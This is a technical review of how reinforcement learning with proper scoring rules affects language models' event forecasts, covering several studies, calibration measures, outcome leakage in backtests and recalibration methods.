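Several groups have trained language models on the outcomes of real events, using a proper score as the reward and leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Each reported better forecasts, and those that measured calibration found that it improved too. It is less clear which features of the training caused the improvements, because few of the groups changed only one thing at a time.

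### Ten thousand Polymarket questions

Turtel and colleagues' 2025 study, which found many forecasts near 0% and 100%, is also one of the fullest accounts of how to prevent them. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating a larger one, DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they chose a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and supplied news headlines from before that date. In later runs, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles.

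The 1,265 test questions also came from Polymarket. One asked whether Southampton would win on 25 February 2025, and another whether London's highest temperature on 16 February would be between 37 and 38°F. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had resolved.

Turtel and colleagues also left out questions that were scheduled to close after they collected the data. If a question about whether something will happen by the end of next year has already resolved, the answer is almost certainly yes, so including such questions would have biased the test. Finally, they had OpenAI's o3 look for headlines that revealed later events and dropped the affected questions.

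The researchers trained the model with standard GRPO and with a version that was identical except that it did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Both versions drew four forecasts per question. The researchers also tried DPO and ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | Checks on the text | Forecasts below 10% or above 90% |
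|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | No | 39.3% |
| GRPO without division | No | 7.9% |
| Run with the extra 100,000 questions | Yes | 13.1% |

The model trained with standard GRPO sometimes included a doubt in its reasoning that its forecast didn't reflect. One answer reads: "Therefore, unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." Suppose the reasoning does miss something one time in twenty, and the event happens in half of those cases. The right forecast is then 97.5%. Rounding it up to 100% adds only 0.0006 to the expected Brier score, so even an undistorted reward does little to discourage the rounding.

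The fall from 39.3% to 7.9% may not all be improvement. London's highest temperature will rarely be in a particular one-degree range, so a good forecaster would often give such questions less than 10%. The right share of extreme forecasts for this test set could be closer to 13.1% than to 7.9%. Determining this requires a measure of calibration as well as a count of extreme forecasts.

### Accuracy and calibration against the market

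| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, with the extra questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without division, with the extra questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The two best models closed a little over a third of the gap between the original model and the market. Some of that gain may come from answering in the right format, since the test counts a missing forecast as 0.25.

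Turtel and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten equal bins of about 126 questions. With bins of that size, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get an ECE of roughly 0.03 by chance. The market's ECE of 0.043 is close to that. The difference between 0.054 and 0.062 means little, especially as the confidence interval for 0.062 runs from 0.041 to 0.082.

The combined ReMax forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of o1, a much larger model. The GRPO version's lead of 0.010 was not statistically significant. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, the result "suggests, but does not establish" that a well-designed reward can partly make up for a smaller model.

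Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading one share on every test question, with a cent added to each price for costs. Trading on the ReMax forecasts made a profit of $52 on $433 spent, compared with $54 on $428 for the GRPO version and $39 for o1. Almost all of the ReMax profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. So the forecasts contained some information that was missing from the market prices. But the simulation hardly tests calibration, because forecasts of 55% and 100% lead to the same one-share bet when the market price is 50%.

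### The safeguards

Turtel and colleagues used several safeguards besides removing the division:

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|
| No division by the standard deviation | Overconfidence | Yes |
| One pass through the questions, in date order | Memorized outcomes | No |
| Early stopping | Collapse late in training | No |
| Penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations | Nonsensical answers | No |
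| Median of several forecasts | Errors from a single odd answer | No |

The penalties addressed a fault in the model trained without the division, whose answers sometimes switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-sentence. A reward based only on the final percentage does not prevent this, because a nonsensical answer can still end in a good forecast. In the larger run, an automatic scorer therefore deducted points in proportion to the amount of gibberish or out-of-place foreign text. It also deducted a fixed amount when the answer lacked an explanation, and could add a bonus for a good one. Gibberish became rarer but did not disappear.

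That run changed the questions and added the penalties at the same time, so the 13.1% figure doesn't isolate the effect of either change on the forecasts. In principle, the penalties could reduce overconfidence under standard GRPO, because they make the rewards vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In the earlier example of four forecasts for a 70% event, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards moved the training target to 84%. If unrelated penalties with a standard deviation of 0.2 were added to those rewards, the target would be about 74%. Turtel and colleagues did not test whether the penalties had this effect.

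Training on questions in date order prevents another kind of leak, but only on the first pass through the data. If a model learns from a March question that a ceasefire has been signed, and then trains on a February question asking whether one will be, it can get a high reward from memory without learning to forecast. Date order doesn't prevent this on the second pass, because the model has already trained on every later event.

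Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order. Their model still improved on later questions after five passes through the data, which suggests that the severe overfitting Turtel and colleagues warn about is not inevitable. But they had about 52,000 questions, each from a different news article, so their result doesn't show that five passes would be safe with a few thousand questions about the same events. Two passes in the Tinker recipe also did no visible damage.

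Early stopping means ending training when performance on a separate set of questions stops improving. Turtel and colleagues list it among their safeguards but don't describe the rule they used. In a later study, *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues chose not to use early stopping. They fixed the amount of training in advance, and calibration still improved.

As a comparison with training, that study also took the median of seven forecasts from an untrained 32-billion-parameter model. The ECE rose slightly on both test sets, from 0.173 to 0.186 and from 0.218 to 0.229, while the Brier score improved on one and got worse on the other. A median removes the effect of an occasional wild forecast, but if most of the seven forecasts are too high, so is their median. Taking the median may help more with a trained model, whose errors are probably less consistent.

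Instructions alone do not seem to prevent overconfidence. Ye and colleagues told their model to give 0 or 1 only to outcomes that were impossible or certain, and warned it that confident errors would be penalized most. The versions they trained with the division still became overconfident.

### A logarithmic reward on 5,120 questions

*Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B with the logarithmic score as the reward. It used GRPO without the division, with four forecasts per question. It limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, the kind of cap that leaves the honest forecast optimal.

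A language model wrote the 5,120 training questions from news published before each forecast date, and another model with access to later news determined the outcomes. Training made one pass through the questions, in 160 batches of 32. The tests used 500 newer questions produced the same way and 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
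|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Generated | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Generated | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Metaculus | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Metaculus | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Metaculus | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |

With only 500 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an ECE of up to about 0.05 by chance, so the trained model's 0.060 is close to the best this test could show. On the 293 Metaculus questions, chance could account for up to about 0.06 of the 0.104.

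The untrained model had a lot of room to improve, because its Brier scores were barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Squaring the ECE roughly estimates how much miscalibration adds to a Brier score. By that measure, better calibration accounts for a little over half of the improvement on both test sets, compared with about a sixth for the ReMax forecasts on Polymarket. A model can become better calibrated just by moving its forecasts towards the overall share of events that happen. Without knowing that share, it is hard to tell how much the 32-billion-parameter model learned about individual events.

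### Mantic's run on gpt-oss-120b

The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in March 2026. The run used about 10,000 generated questions, the Brier reward, eight forecasts per question and no division, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*.

Mantic's model received summaries of research that other AI agents had done on each question. It then described several scenarios and gave each one a weight and a probability curve for when the event would next occur. Software, rather than the model, combined the curves to calculate the chance that the event would happen before the deadline. This method may itself discourage forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, since a smooth curve usually leaves some probability on both sides of the deadline.

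On questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, the model's average score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the leading general-purpose models in the comparison. The scale is

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome),

so 0 is the score for always answering 50%, and 100 is the score for perfect foresight. A rise from 38.6 to 45.8 means that the typical probability given to what actually happened, taken as a geometric mean, rose from about 65% to 69%. Always answering 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored only 22.3. The model was therefore doing much more than repeating the base rate.

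Mantic did not publish an ECE, but the score rules out some kinds of collapse. A forecast of 0.1% for an event that happens scores about −900, so if one forecast in a hundred had missed that badly, the average would have fallen by about nine points, more than the whole gain from training. Milder overconfidence could still have gone unnoticed.

Thinking Machines also reports that training was more stable with the Brier reward than with the logarithmic one. Mantic suggests this is because the Brier score stays between 0 and 1, so the updates vary less. If the lowest allowed forecast is 0.1%, the logarithmic penalty can reach 6.9, and one bad miss can dominate a batch. A logarithmic reward can still work, as it did in the *Future-as-Label* run. The two groups used different models and batch sizes, and Mantic gives no figures for its comparison, so the finding about stability is more useful as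 practical advice than as a measured result.

### Better evidence or better probabilities

A forecaster can improve by finding better information or by judging better how much the information it has should move the forecast. Ye and colleagues separated these by saving the articles that their model found before and after training, and giving them to models that could not search. The table shows the results on the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2:

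| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Most of the improvement came from estimating probabilities better from the same articles. A little came from better articles, since two unrelated models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also forecast slightly better with the articles found after training than with those found before. Even without any articles, the trained model did better than the untrained one, which suggests that it had learned something about how confident to be in general.

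In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training also improved calibration. The model, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, trained for one pass on about 2,100 questions. On 265 test questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.103 in a variant with neither search nor market prices, and from 0.099 to 0.065 when the model could see the market price. The proportional improvement was similar in all three cases, so the model did not need to search to become better calibrated. Training also reduced its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

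Research still matters for accuracy. When Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b without its research summaries and probability curves, the score rose by 3 points instead of 7 and stayed below the full system's score before training.

### Questions without a list of answers

Chandak and colleagues trained mainly on questions whose answers are names or places, about events up to April 2025. They argue that such questions give less noisy rewards than yes-or-no questions because a lucky guess is much less likely. One later question, written by the same method, is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025.

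The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, gave one answer and its probability of being right. The researchers trained it using GRPO without the division and compared three rewards. The first rewarded only correctness and produced such poor probabilities that the model would have scored better by always giving 0% confidence. The second, also used in RLCR, combined a correctness bonus with a Brier penalty. It improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. The third doubled the bonus, which cut these answers to about 4% and gave higher accuracy with equally good probabilities.

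If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right and the model reports p as its probability, its expected reward is p² with the single bonus and p² + p with the double bonus. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.01 or 0.11, compared with zero for "Unknown".

The final model was trained with the double bonus on open-ended questions and the Brier reward alone on about 2,000 yes-or-no questions. Its calibration improved on later forecasting questions and on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, though the paper shows this only in graphs. Its forecasts became less consistent on one check, which tests whether the probabilities it gives to an event and to its opposite add up to 100%. An index of how far a trader could exploit the discrepancy rose from 0.043 to 0.063. Most of the other consistency checks improved.

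Before cleaning, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text. A model trained on 30,000 uncleaned questions became worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. A model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved. Training with a proper score can also teach a model bad habits this way, because a forecast of 100% is correct when the answer is in the prompt but harmful when it isn't.

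The recipe gave mixed results on another model. Ye and colleagues rebuilt it with new questions and applied it to GLM-4.5-Air, the model they used for their own method. The Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on one test set and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on another. The first test puts the recipe at some disadvantage because it requires a probability for every option. The trained model gives only one, so Ye and colleagues spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options. The trained model also searched less than the original, so it based its forecasts on less evidence.

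### Training while the events are still open

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the risk of leaked outcomes by asking about events that had not happened yet. Each day, their system generated about 2,000 yes-or-no questions and kept 500, balanced across subjects. The models then searched the web and stated probabilities. Once the outcomes were known, the system computed the negative Brier score and updated the models with GRPO, using four forecasts per question.

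The researchers trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days and tested each day's saved version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell gradually. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the values.

This result is the least expected of the group, because Han and colleagues don't mention removing the division. If they kept it, overconfidence may not have appeared for several reasons. The training was short, with roughly 2,600 questions over eight days after the system discarded the 36% or so that had no available outcome when it checked. A longer run with the division might have made the forecasts more extreme. The division also does little harm while a model's forecasts for the same question still vary widely. Finally, the models could consult prediction-market sites, so they could have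 improved by learning to copy the market price. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect of this.

### Conditions that went with calibrated forecasts

| Trained model | Reward | Division | Training questions | Passes | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B Polymarket model, GRPO | Brier | No | About 110,000 | 1 | ECE 0.089 to 0.054 |
| Qwen3-32B | Logarithmic | No | 5,120 | 1 | ECE 0.173 to 0.060 |
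| gpt-oss-120b | Brier | No | About 10,000 | Not stated | Not reported |
| Open-ended 8B model | Correctness and Brier | No | About 54,000 | 5 | Improved, in graphs |
| FutureWorld's three models | Brier | Not stated | About 2,600 | 1 | ECE fell, in graphs |

On this evidence, the safest combination is a proper score, no division and thousands of varied questions. The evidence is strongest for removing the division, which was tested in controlled comparisons on both real events and artificial data. It is weaker for training on each question only once. Most of the successful runs did this, but none has a reported comparison with a matching run that used more passes, and the open-ended model improved over five passes.

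The ECE figures can't be used to rank the methods. The 32-billion-parameter model improved more than the 14-billion-parameter one, but it started with a much higher ECE and answered different questions. The runs also differed in the news given to the models, the length of training and the number of forecasts per question. Developers are probably less likely to publish failed runs, so published results may make training on outcomes look more reliable than it is.

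## Why the overfitting is hard to detect and undo

If a model gives an event a 95% chance and the event does not happen, the forecast may still have been right, since one in twenty such events should not happen. If another model gives 100% to an event whose true probability was 70%, and the event happens, the overconfident forecast gets a perfect Brier score. Nobody observes the true probability, so these two outcomes don't show which forecast was wrong.

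A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. A forecast slightly short of certainty avoids this. If events that a model puts at 0.1% really happen 1% of the time, you would need about 300 such forecasts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them happen.

### How many questions a test needs

Take events with a hidden probability of 80% that a model forecasts at 90%. Compared with an honest forecast of 80%, the model's Brier score is 0.03 better when the event happens and 0.17 worse when it does not. The model's average excess loss per question is therefore

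0.8 × (−0.03) + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.01.

The two possible differences are 0.20 apart, so their standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08, eight times the average. Over n independent questions, the standard error is 0.08/√n. The expected excess is two standard errors from zero when n = 256. In general, the number is

n = 16p(1 − p)/(q − p)²,

so halving the error quadruples the number of questions. For a forecast of 85%, it is 1,024.

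These numbers are on the low side, because with 256 questions the measured excess will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. A test needs about 500 questions for an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors, or about 2,000 if the forecast is 85%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) similarly calculated in *Foresight Arena* that detecting a forecaster's advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over market prices takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

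Lee and colleagues suggest early stopping to guard against extreme forecasts, but it works only if developers notice the harm in time. The Tinker recipe has 256 validation questions, so a uniform error of ten percentage points is about the smallest that developers could detect with it.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions makes a test much more sensitive. If the 80% and 90% forecasts were for separate sets of questions, the luck in each set would not cancel out, and each set would need 6,400 questions instead of 256. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared models on the same set of about 1,500 Polymarket questions and found a statistically significant difference of only 0.009 between two Claude models.

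Correlated outcomes raise all these numbers. The earlier formula for the equivalent number of independent questions gives:

| Correlation between any two outcomes | Questions needed, forecast of 90% | Questions needed, forecast of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 0.0005 | about 290 | about 2,100 |
| 0.002 | about 520 | No number is enough |
| 0.004 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

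The table describes a bad case, in which one common cause affects every question. If the questions come in unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the test needs 3.7 times as many questions as it would if all were independent, or about 950 and 3,800. *ForecastBench* (2024), a regularly updated set of forecasting questions, treats its questions as independent in its statistical tests. It acknowledges that this may overstate confidence in the differences between models, but considers a serious error unlikely because the questions cover varied subjects.

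### What the usual measures leave out

Developers first see the training reward, which can rise on a second or later pass through the data because the model has memorized outcomes. On the first pass, most questions are new to the model, so the reward is a fair but noisy test score. For well-calibrated forecasts of 80%, the average Brier score of a batch of 32 questions varies by about 0.04 through luck alone. That is four times as much as the expected score would worsen if the model forecast 90% instead.

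Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, so it does not change when a forecast moves from 70% to 100%. It also barely changed in the experiments on GRPO's division. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

The average Brier score does respond to overconfidence, but it also depends heavily on the questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. One who gives every rare event a 5% chance but improves the average score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall, which looks clearly better.

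A score below 0.25 may not show skill. In Li and colleagues' test, a small Qwen model scored 0.234, but always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored better, at 0.216. Four Claude models, which had no access to news, beat that constant forecast by only 0.024 to 0.033.

A standard way to separate the parts of the score, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) traces to work by Murphy in 1973, is

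Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

To calculate the parts, researchers sort the forecasts into bins. *Uncertainty* is f(1 − f), where f is the share of all events that happened, so it is the same for every forecaster. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between each bin's forecasts and the share of its events that happened. It measures error, so lower is better. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each bin's share and the overall share f. It is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

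Suppose that half of all events happen. Before training, a model forecasts 60% for one half of the questions and 40% for the other half, and it is perfectly calibrated. Training teaches it to separate the events much better, so that 80% of one group and 20% of the other now happen, but it forecasts 95% and 5%:

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
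| 60% and 40%, before training | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 95% and 5%, after training | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |
| 80% and 20%, the honest forecasts after training | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The Brier score improves by almost 0.06 even though the model has become badly overconfident. A developer who looks only at the average score would call the training a success, which it partly is, and would miss a further gain of 0.0225.

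The expected calibration error (ECE) would reveal this fault by rising from 0 to 0.15, but it ignores resolution. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope produces an ECE of exactly zero. Giving 10% to five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others produces an ECE of about 0.01 but a better Brier score, 0.0085 instead of 0.0099. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a real case in which three measures of a model's confidence had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Yet the measure based on agreement among the model's answers had more than twice the resolution of the confidence it stated in words. Part of that gap may come from the questions, since the pooled figures cover a somewhat different set for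 each measure.

Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. If a model forecasts 80% for political events that happen 70% of the time and for an equal number of sports results that happen 90% of the time, its ECE is zero.

Chance also produces some ECE, as in the tests on real events, because forecasts and observed frequencies differ at random (*V-ECE*, 2026). With n questions, ten equal bins and forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 1/√n, or 0.10 for 100 questions, 0.045 for 500 and 0.01 for 10,000. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that the distortion is largest for well-calibrated models and small samples, so a modest rise in ECE during training is especially hard to notice in a model that started out well calibrated.

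The measures can also rank the same forecasters differently. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), all the selected models had a lower ECE than the market's 0.069, and the leading ones had Brier scores close to the market's 0.187. But even the model with the best returns lost money betting at market prices.

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score. But they show that wrongly recorded outcomes can distort the logarithmic score in tests as well as in training. If the true probabilities are spread evenly and 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who never goes below 9% or above 91% gets a better logarithmic score than one who states the true probabilities.

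### Confident forecasts when most answers are no

Many test sets contain more "no" outcomes than "yes" outcomes, so many forecasts near 0% can be justified. Suppose 100 of 1,000 events happen. One model forecasts 2% for all of them. Another forecasts 2% for 800 events, of which 16 happen, and 42% for the other 200, of which 84 happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts of 2% | Share of those events that happened | Accuracy | Brier score |
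|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for everything | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 0.096 |
| 2% or 42% | 800 | 2% | 90% | 0.064 |
| 10% for everything | 0 | | 90% | 0.090 |

Both models make mostly extreme forecasts and have identical accuracy, but they differ in how often the events they put at 2% happened. The first model's overconfidence is hard to see in the average score because it raises the Brier score by only 0.006 compared with the constant forecast of 10%. A tester therefore needs to examine the extreme forecasts on their own and count the surprises separately for low and high forecasts.

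Market prices can also help identify which extreme forecasts had support at the time. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets, 73% of which resolved "no", at five points in each market's life. Every model did worse than the market when the price was below 10% or above 90%, with Brier scores 1.7 to 2.7 times as high, but seven of the ten beat the market when the price was between 40% and 60%.

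So forecasts near 0% were often justified in this test, and the market made more of the justified ones. When Claude Opus 4.5's forecast differed by more than 20 percentage points from a market price near 0% or 100%, it won only 19.8% of the comparisons, but it won 80.9% when the market price was near 50%. A market price near 50% therefore doesn't by itself show that an extreme forecast is unsupported. *TimeSeek* gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and forecasts of the same market on different dates share one outcome.

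### Tests on past events

The cleanest test for overfitting is to record the model's forecasts on questions that haven't been resolved yet and wait for the outcomes. This can take months or years, and developers may have replaced the model by then.

Some faults in forecasts can be detected before the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities for related events, and found substantial inconsistencies. But no one can guarantee a profit by betting against a model that gives one candidate 100% and all the others 0%, so the test can't detect overconfidence when the probabilities are consistent.

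Most researchers therefore test models on events that have already resolved, while trying to withhold later information. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this can make a forecaster look better than it is, beginning with the choice of questions. One test set of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of that set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another set was trivial for the same reason. A forecast of 100% is correct on such a question in the test, but it may be reckless on a similar question about the future. Turtel and colleagues avoided this bias toward early "yes" answers in their Polymarket test. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the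 time of the test.

Questions written from news articles have a related bias, because news mostly reports things that happened. One generated question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. A small language model from 2021, given no news articles, answered more than 80% of a balanced set of such questions correctly. It was right on only 55% of questions from Metaculus and 59% of questions from Manifold.

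Search engines can also leak information about later events. A web page may keep its original date after an update, and a present-day ranking system may rank pages higher because they became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the dates to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Deleting pages that state the outcome doesn't correct the ranking of the remaining pages.

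A model's official knowledge cutoff also doesn't guarantee that it knows nothing about later events. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a 15 November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when its instructions gave a later cutoff. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit. Leaving a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the test questions would help, but models are being replaced sooner after their cutoffs, which leaves fewer questions and shorter forecasts to test.

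A common check for leaks, comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff, can give a false alarm because a model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff itself, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes.

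Even a partial leak can give most of the benefit of knowing the outcome. Suppose the forecast for an event that happened would have been 60% without the leak, and the leaked information moves it halfway to the outcome, to 80%. The Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three quarters of the improvement from knowing the answer.

Overconfident forecasters can also get the best scores without any leak. In an example by Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether every later event has a two-thirds or a one-third chance. The honest forecast is 50%, with an average logarithmic score of −0.69. Forecasting two thirds throughout scores −0.64 if the chance is two thirds and −0.87 if it is one third, which is worse on average. But if some forecasters bet on each side of the coin, those who guessed right will score better than the honest one.

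The coin could stand for an election that affects a year of political questions. A developer who tests many saved versions of a model on that year's questions and keeps the best may accidentally select an overconfident one. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing on several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that no single event affects all of them.

### Forecasts that reach 90% and fail

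A model's repeated forecasts of the same event contain evidence that separate forecasts do not. A calibrated forecaster's future forecasts must average out to the current one, as the 90% and 30% in the SpaceX example averaged out to 66%.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, used this property to calculate how often a forecast should reach an extreme and then fail. Suppose that a team starts with a 60% chance of winning, and that its forecast moves in small steps until the match ends:

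1. The forecasts that never reach 90% all end at 0%. For the average to stay at 60%, two thirds of the forecasts must reach 90%, since 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6.
2. One in ten of those then fails, so the team reaches 90% and loses in 6.7% of matches.
3. The opponent starts at 40%. By the same steps, it reaches 90% and loses in 4.4% of matches.

The total is 11.1%, or one match in nine, for any starting forecast between 10% and 90%. For any threshold x above the favourite's starting forecast, the frequency is (1 − x)/x, which is about 5% at 95% and 1% at 99%. If forecasts move in jumps, the true frequency can be lower but not higher, so more failures than this are evidence of miscalibration.

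Pipping-Gamón and Wyner applied the test to the win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published during American football and basketball games from 2018 to 2024. For each game, they calculated how unusual the losing team's highest forecast would be if the forecasts were calibrated. Peaks that should occur in at most 5% of games occurred in 4.6% of 1,832 football games but 7.0% of 8,261 basketball games, so only the basketball forecasts clearly departed from the benchmark. Overconfidence could explain the basketball result, but so could delays, rounding or other flaws in the published figures.

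The same calculation applies to any yes-or-no question, with "yes" and "no" as the two teams. It needs forecasts of the same event on several dates, like those of Ye and colleagues. For 100 independent events whose first forecasts are between 10% and 90%, a calibrated model should at some point give 90% or more to the wrong outcome in about 11 cases at most. Twenty such cases would be nearly three standard errors above that limit.

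The test should be good at detecting the collapse that GRPO's division can cause. If a model forecasts 99% whenever the true probability passes 50%, its forecast for the wrong outcome could reach 99% in up to 80% of events whose true probability starts at 60%, compared with about 1% for a calibrated model. But the test needs resolved events, and forecasts made on only a few dates can miss the peaks between them.

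### Recalibration after training

Developers can try to correct a trained model's forecasts without changing the model. They fit a curve that relates its stated probabilities to outcomes on a separate set of resolved questions, then use the curve to adjust later forecasts. A common version, *Platt scaling*, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant and may add a second constant. A multiplier of 0.47 turns 95% into 80% and 5% into 20%, which would fully correct the overconfident model's forecasts in the earlier table.

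The multiplier has to suit the model. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a test of a fixed multiplier of √3, which moves forecasts away from 50% (70% becomes 81%) to correct language models' supposed tendency to stay too close to it. The multiplier worsened the average Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Fitting a recalibration curve requires enough independent questions, as any calibration test does, and a curve fitted in one period may not suit the next. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, none of which included language models. Smooth curves related to Platt scaling did best on yes-or-no tasks. Methods that sort forecasts into bins often improved ECE but worsened the Brier score, and in one group of 832 experiments no method consistently beat leaving the forecasts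 alone. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls for a direct comparison between training with a proper score and recalibrating afterwards, using the same data, model and amount of computation.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that recalibration can reduce only the reliability part of the loss. Recalibration adjusts each forecast based only on its value, so two questions with the same forecast get the same corrected forecast. If a model gives 98% to one event and 99.9% to another, a recalibration curve can lower them to, say, 70% and 90%, provided that the difference reflected real evidence. If the model gives both events 100%, the corrected forecasts stay equal. Platt scaling can't change forecasts of 100%, because their odds are infinite, so developers must either cap them first or replace them with an observed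 frequency.

Bereket and Leskovec's artificial data show how much a collapse costs. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the expected Brier scores are:

| Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 0.167 |
| 99% above one half, 1% below | 0.245 |
| The same forecasts recalibrated to 75% and 25% | 0.188 |

Recalibration removes about three quarters of the damage. The rest remains because recalibration gives 75% to both an event with a 55% chance and one with a 95% chance. Averaging several answers can recover some of the difference if the model sometimes answers 0% and sometimes 100% to the same question. If it always answers 100%, the developers need new forecasts, either from a version of the model saved before the collapse or from further training.

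## Replacing the binary outcome with a less noisy target

Further training is as noisy as before if the target is still 0 or 1. Developers can avoid much of this noise by rewarding the model for coming close to an estimate of the hidden probability, such as a market price or the share of similar past events that happened. Such an estimate varies less than a single outcome, but it may be consistently too high or too low.

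### When outcomes overtake a biased estimate

Replace the outcome y in the Brier reward with any target t. The average penalty is then

(q − average of t)² + variance of t,

so training favours the average value of the target. For outcomes, that average is p. For a price that is always ten points too high, it is p plus ten points, and no amount of extra data corrects it.

Take n comparable events with the same hidden probability. The average of their outcomes has a squared error of p(1 − p)/n, the same luck term that made copying past outcomes costly. A price with a persistent error b has a squared error of b², however many events there are. The two are equal when

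n = p(1 − p)/b².

With p = 0.5 and an error of ten points, the price is a better guide than the outcomes until there are more than 0.25/0.01 = 25 events.

| Persistent error in the price | Events needed, p = 0.5 | Events needed, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 | 225 |
| 5 points | 100 | 36 |
| 10 points | 25 | 9 |
| 20 points | 6 | 2 |

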